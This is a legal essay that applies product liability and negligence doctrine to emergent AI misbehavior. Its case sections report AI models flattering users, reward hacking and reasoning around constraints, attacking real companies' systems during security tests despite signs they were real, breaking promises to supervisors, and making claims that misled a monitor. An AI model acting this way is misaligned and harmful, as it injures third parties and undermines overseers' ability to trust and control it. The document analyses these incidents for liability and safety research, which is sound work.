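# Design defects, manufacturing defects and negligence as frames for emergent AI misbehavior

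## What the law asks when a product injures someone

Product liability law determines when the maker or seller of a product must pay for the harm it does. In the United States it is mostly state law, and judges developed much of it during the twentieth century, in individual cases about products such as cars, power tools and soda bottles. AI models fit it awkwardly because a developer trains a model on data and feedback instead of writing its behavior line by line. Training sometimes produces a *learned goal*, a stable tendency to pursue some outcome that no programmer specified. *Emergent misbehavior* is harmful conduct by a model that its developer neither specified nor wanted. A court hearing a victim's case must decide what sort of wrong, if any, the developer committed. The existing rules are easiest to understand through the simpler products they were developed for.

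### Three ways for a bottle to go wrong

Product liability falls mostly under tort law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes legally recognized harm to a person or property. The most familiar tort is negligence, or carelessness, which has four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage.

In negligence law, a company that bottles fizzy drinks has a duty to take reasonable care towards the people who will handle its bottles. It breaches that duty if it skips an inspection that a careful bottler would carry out. A customer whose hand is cut when a bottle bursts must then prove causation, by showing that the bottle would not have burst but for the skipped inspection and that the link between the two is close enough for a court to accept. The customer must also have suffered damage of a kind that courts compensate.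 A cut hand easily qualifies, but courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims over purely financial losses such as lost revenue.

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known formula for how much care is reasonable in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a dispute over a barge that broke loose in New York harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Under his formula, a precaution is required when its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by its size (L), or B < PL. Suppose a pressure test costs half a cent a bottle and would catch the one bottle in 100,000 that would otherwise burst and do $2,900 of injury. The expected harm is 2.9 cents a bottle, so a bottler that skips the test is careless. If the test cost five cents, skipping it would be reasonable. Jurors seldom do this calculation explicitly, and "reasonable" normally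 permits some sloppiness, selfishness and ignorance, as Rothstein and Coleman (2022) put it in *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence*.

Now suppose the bottler inspects everything and a bottle bursts anyway. If that one bottle had a hairline crack that no inspection could have found, it had a manufacturing defect, meaning that it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised" in making and marketing it. If the glass matched the drawings, but the drawings called for a neck so thin that every bottle of that shape is fragile, the bottle had a design defect. A product has a design defect when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks, and leaving out that alternative makes the product "not reasonably safe". A bottle has a warning defect if it is sound but will burst in a freezer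 and has no warning about this on its label.

These definitions come from section 2 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The Institute is a private organization of judges, practicing lawyers and professors. It describes a Restatement as a clear formulation of judge-made law, written mainly for courts and phrased the way a judge would announce a rule (American Law Institute, 2025). It is not a statute. *Relying on Restatements* (Balganesh, 2022) notes that courts in every American jurisdiction cite Restatements, but no court has to follow one merely because the Institute published it. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt the products liability volume, though it acknowledged that some of the volume's principles had informed its thinking.

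The label changes what the injured person has to prove. For the cracked bottle, it doesn't matter how careful the maker was. This rule is called *strict liability*, and it applies to everyone in the chain of sale. In an illustration from the Restatement, the glassmaker, the bottler and the liquor store are all liable for an exploding champagne bottle, although each took reasonable care. For the thin-necked bottle, the injured person usually has to show that the maker could have designed it better.

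CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open law casebook, includes a Texas case about the difference between manufacturing and design defects. Tiburicio Ledesma blamed a manufacturing defect for the crash of his nearly new Ford truck, and a jury awarded him $215,380. In 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had asked jurors only whether some condition of the truck made it unreasonably dangerous. They should also have had to find that the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. Without that requirement, the question could have covered a design defect too, and in Texas a design claim requires proof of a safer alternative, which nobody had asked the jury to consider.

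### How liability without fault came about

For much of the nineteenth century, an injured customer could rarely argue in court that a manufacturer had been careless. Under the doctrine of privity, a person could generally sue a manufacturer only if the two had a contract, and manufacturers increasingly sold through shops. Rothstein and Coleman trace the rule to *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an 1842 English decision about a mail coach that broke down. American courts adopted the rule and then made exceptions for especially dangerous goods, beginning in 1852 with a mislabeled jar of poison.

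The Court of Appeals of New York's *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916) largely ended the rule for negligence claims. Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer, and he was thrown from it when the defective wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from a supplier and had not inspected it. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care if its product will foreseeably endanger people when carelessly made, and if it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. The chief judge dissented, noting that the supplier had sold Buick eighty thousand wheels and that none had proved defective before this accident. MacPherson won, but he had to prove that Buick had been careless. He would have had no case if Buick had inspected the wheel properly and missed the flaw.

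The Supreme Court of California's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944) exposed that limit. Gladys Escola, a waitress, was putting bottles in a refrigerator when the fourth one exploded in her hand and cut through nerves and muscle. A colleague threw the pieces away. Escola told the court she could not identify any specific careless act. An engineer from the glass company testified that it tested roughly one new bottle in 600 at 450 pounds per square inch, against less than 50 in normal use, and that its tests were "pretty near" infallible. The tests were not repeated on used bottles before they went back into service. The majority held that the jury could infer carelessness from the accident itself, under a rule called *res ipsa loquitur*. According to a later history of the case, *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound*, she won $2,900.

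Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought the reasoning dishonest. He argued that if juries may find a bottler careless however good its evidence of care, they are already imposing liability without negligence, and courts should do so openly. He also argued that a manufacturer can anticipate some hazards and guard against their recurrence, while the public cannot. The manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost across all its customers, whereas bearing that cost alone could ruin the injured person. And the victim can hardly rebut a company's account of its own factory, since manufacturing processes are often "valuable secrets". This argument about secrecy and proof carries over most directly to AI, where an outsider knows even less about how the product was made.

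Traynor got his rule nineteen years later in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc* (1963), writing for a unanimous Supreme Court of California. William Greenman was using a combination power tool to turn a block of wood into a chalice when the wood flew out and struck his forehead. The court held a manufacturer strictly liable when it markets an article, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it, and a defect in the article injures someone. The court said the rule was meant to put the cost of injuries on manufacturers rather than on people "who are powerless to protect themselves". Greenman's experts had blamed inadequate set screws and described better ways of fastening the parts. A lawyer today would probably plead that as a design defect, but the opinion refers to a defect "in design and manufacture" without separating the two, and the distinction made no legal difference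 in 1963.

The American Law Institute then spread the idea nationwide through section 402A of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965). William Prosser prepared the section, and successive drafts widened it from food to products for "intimate bodily use" and then to all products. It made the seller of a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user liable even if the seller had taken all possible care. By 1976, forty-two states and the District of Columbia had adopted strict product liability in tort. In a remark that Rothstein and Coleman cite, Prosser guessed that fewer than one case in a hundred might succeed under strict liability but fail under negligence. His guess may well have been right for bottles, since jurors could usually infer a lapse, but it is less reassuring for products that often turn out defective despite the maker's best efforts.

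### Why design claims drifted back toward fault

When the Institute wrote section 402A, most product cases concerned flaws like the crack in the glass. In the following decades plaintiffs increasingly challenged designs and warnings, and the reasons for strict liability suited those claims less well, as Sharkey (2024) explains in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. A court can judge the cracked bottle by comparing it with the maker's own drawings, without deciding how safe a bottle ought to be. That comparison doesn't help with the thin-necked bottle, because the design itself is in question. Any bottle could be thicker, but thicker glass costs more and weighs more, so somebody must decide how much danger is acceptable at what price. Courts began to tell juries to weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, a test much like Hand's formula.

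The 1998 Restatement went further and made a reasonable alternative design part of the definition of a defective design. Twerski and Henderson (2009), in *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, described a contradiction in the older law, where courts applied a fault standard but explained the results in the rhetoric of strict liability. They were the Restatement's drafters and so were defending their own work, but others saw the same shift toward fault. *A Comparative Analysis of Minnesota Products Liability Law and the Restatement (Third)* concludes that one can no longer deny that negligence principles control design and warning claims in Minnesota.

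The shift to weighing a product's risk against its utility is incomplete. In *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations*, Clune (2024) counts about half the states as having abandoned or restricted the older test, which looks to the safety that ordinary consumers expect, in favor of this weighing. Sharkey adds that few courts insist on an alternative design as strictly as the Restatement does, although most use some form of risk-utility weighing for designs and a reasonableness test for warnings. Rothstein and Coleman reject the charge that risk-utility weighing is just negligence under another name, and set out five ways to keep it while holding makers to a stricter standard. A stricter rule is therefore possible, but in most states today a developer facing a design claim would mainly argue over whether it could reasonably have built something safer.

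### Whether software is a product at all

Strict liability covers products. Someone harmed by a service, such as a doctor's or an architect's, must normally prove negligence. Software has features of both. If a court decides that an AI model is a service, the distinction between manufacturing and design defects no longer applies, and the only question is whether the defendant was negligent.

To decide whether something is a product, courts have traditionally asked whether it is tangible, with odd results. In a case that Sharkey discusses, readers became severely ill from mushrooms they had picked with the help of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book as a product, reasoning that its paper and print might be one but its ideas were not. Yet courts had treated aeronautical charts as products. An AI system has since put someone in the hospital by misidentifying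 a poisonous mushroom, and it is not obvious whether its answer is more like the chart or the book. Sharkey would drop the tangibility test and look at the reasons for strict liability, above all mass production and the risk of widespread harm. On that approach, a chatbot that millions of people use in the same form is a product, while a system tuned to imitate one law firm's work looks more like a service. The Restatement draws a similar line between mass-marketed and custom software.

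By contrast, Gabison and Xian (2025) argue in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user) become more like services as they grow more autonomous, so a negligence rule may suit them better. The two views can both be right about different systems. Sharkey's reasons are strongest for the underlying model, which the developer makes once and supplies to everybody. An unwanted goal that arises in training is a feature of that model.

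Product liability also requires a sale or some other commercial distribution. Section 1 of the Restatement applies to those "engaged in the business of selling or otherwise distributing products". A developer that runs a model only inside its own company has done neither, so a stranger whom the model injures would probably have to prove negligence. Under section 2, the defect must also exist when the product is sold or distributed. Critics object that AI systems keep learning after release, and Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, answers that the law on medicines already deals with risks that emerge only in use. The objection has less force for a goal acquired in training, because the goal is present at release even if it affects behavior only later.

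### The puzzle

Such a goal resembles the crack in the glass in that nobody at the company wanted it. But a crack affects one bottle among many thousands, whereas a trained model is a file of numbers that the developer copies exactly, so every copy has the goal, just as every thin-necked bottle has the weakness. The closest factory equivalent is a bad batch, where a badly set machine weakens a whole day's output. Even then, the manufacturer can compare the bottles with its drawings and with sound bottles from other days. A developer has no engineering drawing of its model's goals, and there may be no sound copy of the model anywhere.

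An unwanted learned goal is therefore unintended, like a manufacturing defect, and present in every copy, like a design defect. If a court gives more weight to what the developer intended, the developer is liable no matter how careful it was. If the court gives more weight to the goal's presence in every copy, the victim will usually have to show that a safer model was practicable. That may require evidence about a training process that its developers only partly understand.

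## How unwanted goals arise in a trained model

### What the developer decides

A developer builds a chatbot in stages, and its staff make decisions at each one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the stages for the models in ChatGPT. The company starts with a base model already trained on a vast amount of text to predict how a passage continues. In *supervised fine-tuning*, engineers collect ideal responses, written by people or by existing models, and train the base model to produce similar ones. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and the training software adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

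Engineers call the score the *reward*, and it usually combines several signals. OpenAI's signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the company's Model Spec. The Model Spec is a *behavior specification*, a published statement of how the model should act. People at the company decide which signals to use and how to weight them. They run automated tests, talk to the model, and try it on a small number of users before someone approves the launch. They also choose safeguards outside the model, such as filters for dangerous requests, and write the system prompt, a standing instruction the model receives before each conversation.

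A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Nobody chooses them; the training software sets them through a huge number of small adjustments. The behavior specification affects the weights only through the examples and scores that people or other models prepare using it. A clear rule against flattery can still have little effect if flattering answers earn high scores.

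### What training adds unasked

Training strengthens whatever habits earn a high score, and different habits can earn the same score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites two older examples. Researchers rewarded a game-playing program for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right. A program for detecting pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray. Both programs did well in training, so their scores didn't reveal the problem.

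*Reward hacking* means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that just prints the answers a test expects. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts accordingly. A reward-seeking model may leave the test alone because it expects a grader to catch any cheating. It then behaves as the developer wanted, but its reason for doing so will no longer apply once it works without a grader.

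Some unwanted traits arise before reinforcement learning begins. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied such traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had received only supervised fine-tuning, including confusion about the date and, in a highly contrived test, blackmail. Both came largely from the "teacher", the existing model that had written the example responses. For some small sets of prompts, deleting the examples did not remove the trait, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did. The researchers still don't know which features of the data carry such traits, so a developer can pass on a trait even after removing every objectionable example it finds.

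Ordinary performance scores are an unreliable way to detect unwanted behavior in a trained model. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled settings in which language models learned shortcuts, such as overstating the correctness of their answers or behaving safely only when the situation looked like a test. It reports that the normal score sometimes stayed level or rose while the shortcut became more common, and that some shortcuts became harder to remove once the model had learned them.

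In three of the four cases below, the problem came from the trained model itself, and in the other it came from the system that delivers the model's answers.

### Case A: the GPT-4o update that flattered people

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model was noticeably *sycophantic*, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

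The update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when engineers tested them separately. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so rewarding the model for a thumbs-up probably made it more agreeable. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the new signal.

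Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good and users in the small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they mostly mentioned tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of the company's pre-launch tests measured it, and its research on related problems such as emotional reliance had not become part of the launch process. OpenAI therefore had to weigh favorable test results against a few testers' unease. It decided to launch, and a week later said this had been "the wrong call".

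By Sunday, April 27, staff could see the model was not behaving as they wanted. They changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about behavior block a release even when user trials look good.

The result went against OpenAI's own published Model Spec, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". But OpenAI had also chosen the signal that probably pushed the model toward sycophancy. The legal frames differ on whether OpenAI's intentions should be judged by the specification or by the reward. People have since sued over GPT-4o's conduct.

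### Case B: cheating that spread

The second case is an experiment that Anthropic and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published in November 2025 as *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Researchers use *misalignment* for a gap between what a model pursues and what its developer wants. The model learned to cheat in the sort of reinforcement learning that a company uses to train its commercial models, and then misbehaved outside the tasks on which it had cheated. Højmark and colleagues suggest that this happens because the model comes to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the work.

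For a study of reward hacking, Anthropic deliberately trained a variant of Claude Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged cheating. It then gave the variant a simulated security exercise that the model could complete only by attacking an outside company. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs, with an uncertainty range of roughly 26% to 52%. Eight other Claude models that had not been trained to cheat in this way did not carry out the attack in any run.

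The effect appears in more than one company's models. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that others had trained to cheat. When they changed its beliefs about what a grader wanted, its behavior shifted 86 percentage points in the grader's favor, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes some of the same spread outside a company's production training.

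Two remedies have some support. A developer can find and repair the flawed training tasks, so that cheating earns no reward. It can also use *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that exploiting the scoring is acceptable in this exercise. The idea is that a student asked to look for loopholes learns less about dishonesty than one who finds them in secret. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that the method sounds insane but expects it to work on more capable models too, up to a point. Højmark and colleagues call it a partial remedy because it can still produce undesirable behavior elsewhere.

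The researchers produced the cheating deliberately, so the case serves here to illustrate something a commercial developer could do by accident. Flawed tasks do occur in ordinary training. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment reports that the company's automated classifier found mild forms of what it calls biased reasoning in about 2% to 4% of the training episodes of five recent models. In these episodes, the model recognized a constraint and then argued for getting around it. For Mythos 5, one of the five, the most common form was reasoning that the tests would not check whether it had broken a rule.

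### Case C: security tests that reached real companies

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organizations' computer systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. A September assessment added a fourth, from January 2026. A search of about 481 million further transcripts found no others as serious.

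The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, an outside firm, built the test environment. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The instructions also did not list the systems the models were allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the security safeguards that accompany Anthropic's released products.

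Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, the model wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 found a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, recognized that the company was real, and attacked it anyway, downloading and altering users' records. An internal research model broke into one outside system and stopped once it realized that the system was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible, then tried eight times to give up. The command for giving up didn't work, and the model went on to enter a third party's machine.

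Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models had apparently mistaken real targets for part of the exercise. It withdrew that account in September and now attributes the incidents to two tendencies: biased reasoning, in this case a readiness to explain away evidence that the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing a task.

The revision is based partly on replays, in which researchers restarted the models partway through an incident and changed what the models saw. Clearer signs that the situation was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7's behavior depended mainly on what it was permitted to do. It engaged the real company's system in about 69% of unaltered replays, in about 23% when a notice on the system said that access was forbidden, and in none when the person running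 the exercise prohibited it. A sentence or two of prohibition in the original instructions might therefore have prevented its attack.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 12% for Claude Sonnet 5. These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior and a model that concluded it was in a simulation was correct. The differences between models are more informative, because they suggest that the tendency varies widely with training.

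Anthropic found no single root cause. Mild biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 2.0% late in training, so the rewards did not obviously encourage it. Anthropic did identify a consequential choice it had made between two trained versions of the model. The first included some early *alignment environments*, such as impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure. The second left them out and added a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions. Anthropic chose the second, which employees found much more usable, although it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was within the variation the company had previously seen between training runs.

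It now considers the removal of those environments a mistake caused by imperfect information. In a later experiment, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a broader set of alignment environments. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy averaged 5.2 before this additional training and 2.8 after it, while the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. This is the most direct comparison in any case between the model a developer chose and a safer one it could have built. At the time, however, the developer's staff had little evidence that the environments would help and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy.

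Simpler precautions were also available. Properly isolating the test environment would have prevented all four incidents, and Anthropic found that its standard security filters would have blocked the three it studied in depth. However, one of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written claims about a simulation led the monitor to find nothing wrong. The configuration error is only part of the explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the live internet in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff had deliberately given it internet access.

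All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in pre-release tests, so the victims were strangers rather than customers. This matters because strict liability covers only products that a company sells or distributes.

### Case D: a sound model, badly delivered

A trained model runs on thousands of machines, and software routes each request to one of them. Faults in the machines or the software can spoil an answer even when the model's weights are unchanged. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude complained of poor or inconsistent responses, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three infrastructure bugs, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

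According to a status notice reproduced by Willison (2025), one bug degraded "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with a greater effect in the last week. Another bug affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic later added the older Opus 3 to the list of affected models in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025).

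The timeline from FAUN.dev identifies the faults as a routing error, a misconfiguration that corrupted outputs, and a mistake in how a compiler translated part of the software for Google's AI chips. Engineers reversed the misconfiguration on September 2. The last routing fix, for customers using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, came on September 18. None of the repairs involved retraining. In its account, which Willison quotes, Anthropic blamed "infrastructure bugs alone".

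Neither the notice nor the log contains a report of an injury, but one could occur if a corrupted answer gave a nurse the wrong dose of a drug. The next person to ask the same question might well get the right dose. Unlike in the other cases, investigators could use the sound weights to get a correct version to compare with the faulty output.

A similar episode in 2026 is harder to classify. Complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, went on for six weeks, and the underlying weights were again unaffected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) reports that the causes this time were three product changes the company had shipped in March and April. Such changes are decisions about how the tool should work, so trouble can reflect a developer's choices even when the weights are sound.

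### How much a developer could have predicted

In February 2025, two months before the GPT-4o update, Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of code with undisclosed security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave hostile or harmful answers about a fifth of the time. The effect did not appear when the prompts in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. After that, developers had public evidence that bad conduct learned in narrow training can spread to unrelated tasks, and that the apparent reason for the conduct affects whether it does. The November 2025 experiment provided similar evidence for reinforcement learning, months before most of the incidents in Case C.

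More reinforcement learning can also make a model respond more strongly to what it has learned about its grader's preferences. Højmark and colleagues took copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two versions of each copy, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both versions then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The early copy broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completion and 24% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late copy, the figures were 87% and 9%.

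Such results don't establish that every training run produces a reward-seeker. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish copies from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. A court could not infer from the o3 figures alone that another company's model had the same tendency, so an expert would have to test that model.

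Researchers are also using mathematics from evolutionary biology to work out why traits spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates a model with a trait that the reward function ignores. It keeps the reward the same and varies how common the trait is at the start and how strongly it correlates with good answers. The trait becomes more common when the correlation is positive and rarer when it is negative. Flattery could spread this way if answers that users like for other reasons also tend to flatter them.

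*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a formula for the speed of the process:

$$\Delta\theta = \kappa\eta \cdot \pi \cdot \bar{A}$$

Here Δθ is how far one batch of training pushes the model toward a behavior, π is how often the behavior already occurs, Ā is how far above average answers containing it score, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. If two behaviors have the same scoring advantage, one that occurs in 10% of answers gets ten times the push of one that occurs in 1%. The team set the constant from a single run and used a related equation to predict how much each part of the reward would improve across 318 runs. The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.79, out of a maximum of 1.

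A developer could in principle measure a behavior's frequency and its scoring advantage before reinforcement learning starts. But it would have to know which behavior to measure, and in Case A no launch test measured sycophancy. The size of a change in behavior is also harder to forecast than its direction. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) reports 18 runs in which researchers raised the reward for certain kinds of formatting. Standard theory predicts that halving the penalty for drifting away from the original model doubles the eventual change. The fitted results imply that it would increase the change by only about 38%.

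Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a more general framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. One of its predictions is that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across tasks, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every exercise, while a trick for one coding test doesn't help in the next. The toy model in *Physics of RL* also suggests this. If this is right, making training tasks more diverse, an obvious precaution against narrow shortcuts, can encourage reward-seeking.

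Remedies are uncertain because alignment training often generalizes poorly, as Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies models' internal workings. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. However, the extra alignment environments did reduce Mythos 5's biased reasoning in situations outside its training.

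Developers seem to do best with failures they can already define and measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training fixes for ten known problems, including sycophancy. The best fixes significantly reduced the targeted failures, held up in separate audits, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Because these results date from 2026, they don't establish what a developer could have done about sycophancy in April 2025.

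### The four cases compared

The table rates the cases on five factual questions and uses "foreseeable" in its everyday sense. The row on repeat training is the least certain because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported retraining the same model from scratch to see whether the problem returns.

| Question | Case A: sycophantic update | Case B: cheating that spreads | Case C: intrusions during tests | Case D: serving fault |
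|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was it intended? | No. The Model Spec discouraged it, but OpenAI chose the reward signals. | The researchers intended the cheating. A commercial developer would want neither the cheating nor its spread. | No. Anthropic wanted attacks on the fictional targets only. | No. |
| Do all copies share it? | Yes, every copy of the update. | Yes, every copy of the affected model. | Yes, every copy of a given model has the tendency, but it appears only in some situations. | No. It affected some requests, and the weights were sound. |
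| Would a repeat training run reproduce it? | Probably, with the same data and reward signals. | Probably. Related experiments found similar effects, though their strength may vary. | Uncertain. Rates differ widely between models, and the cause is only partly known. | No. Training did not cause it. |
| Was it foreseeable? | Largely. Staff had discussed the risk, but no launch test measured it. | By late 2025, yes in general terms. The particular misconduct is harder to predict. | In part. Anthropic had seen milder forms, but its tests did not reveal the severity. | Serving faults in general, yes. These particular bugs, less clearly. |
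| Was a remedy known? | Yes. OpenAI could keep or restore the earlier version. | In part. Repairing flawed tasks and inoculation prompting both help. | In part. Isolation would have prevented these incidents, but the value of alignment environments became clear only later. | Yes, once engineers had found the bugs. |

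## Misbehavior as a manufacturing defect

Under section 2(a) of the Third Restatement, reprinted by CALI, a product has a manufacturing defect if it "departs from its intended design even though all possible care was exercised", so proof of careful inspection is no defense. The injured person has to show that the product departed from the design before it left the maker, and that the departure caused the injury. They don't have to show that the injury was foreseeable, as Tschider (2024) points out in *Humans Outside the Loop*. The maker can still argue that someone altered the product afterwards or that the user misused it.

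Courts accept such a harsh rule partly because a departure from the intended design usually indicates carelessness, and proving that carelessness would be expensive for the victim and would seldom change the result. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan describes relieving victims of this burden of proof as an early and influential justification for strict liability. He adds that in practice the rule tends to make the inference of carelessness conclusive.

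Alexander (2025), writing on a blog that sides with drug and device makers, quotes California's standard jury instruction, under which a product is also defective if it differs from "other typical units of the same product line". A juror there can compare the burst bottle with either the design drawings or other typical bottles from the same line.

### The argument from the developer's own words

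A victim's lawyer could argue that the developer's published behavior specification shows what it meant to make, so a model that does something the specification rules out departs from its intended design. The lawyer could add that, since care is irrelevant under section 2(a), it makes no difference how hard the developer tried to prevent the behavior or whether anyone knew how to prevent it.

For the GPT-4o update, the plaintiff's lawyer would compare the Model Spec's passage on sycophancy with a transcript of the model flattering the victim. The lawyer would not have to pay an expert to explain reward signals or propose a better training recipe, and that expert work is the expensive part of a design claim.

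The two factual steps will often be easy to prove, because the specification is public and the transcript shows what the model did. But if a specification requires the model to be both warm and honest, the parties may dispute whether a particular answer complied. The legal steps are harder, because the court must accept that a specification counts as a "design" and that a flaw present in every copy of a product can be a departure from that design.

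### Training as a factory process

In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) compares a training run to a factory, with data as the raw material and the weights as the output, to argue that there is a "compelling case" for treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect.

Herbosch's reasoning depends on how a court defines the product. On a broad definition, the product includes both the finished system and the training process, so everything the developer did in training is part of the design. On a narrow definition, the product is only the set of parameters and operations that turn an input into an output. Training data is then comparable to a material used to make the product, and bad data to bad steel. Herbosch is more cautious in the body of the article than in its opening summary. He acknowledges that no established case law treats training data this way, and that bad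 data is only one source of wrong outputs. He thinks the right definition probably depends on the circumstances, such as whether the developer or the customer did most of the training.

The narrow definition also makes it hard to show a departure from the design. If the design consists of the parameters themselves, every copy matches it perfectly. To find a departure, a court would have to imagine the parameters that good data would have produced, and no specification of those parameters exists.

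Herbosch's argument works best where data failed to meet the engineers' own standard, as with mislabeled X-rays or a coding exercise whose automatic checker accepts a program that merely prints the expected answers. Many unwanted traits have a different origin. The thumbs-up data behind the GPT-4o update presumably recorded what users liked accurately. When Engels and Nanda deleted objectionable examples from some of their training sets, the trait they were studying persisted. An inspector checking either dataset for errors might have approved it.

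Tschider doubts that the factory comparison can settle the matter. In ordinary manufacturing, designers test prototypes and then hand over a finished design document. AI developers repeatedly train, test and adjust a model until they release it, so design and manufacture converge. One court could call a particular step manufacturing and hold the developer strictly liable, while another could call it design and require proof much like that in a negligence case. If the system keeps learning after release, neither stage has a clear end.

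### Flaws that run through a whole product line

Ramakrishnan concludes that when a chatbot encourages a user's suicide or confirms a psychotic user's delusions, the failure probably cannot count as a manufacturing defect. He writes that lawyers generally understand such defects as flaws in the construction of a particular product, "rather than flaws that inhere in an entire product line". He is open to some form of strict liability for the worst failures, but thinks it would more accurately be described as liability for a defective design.

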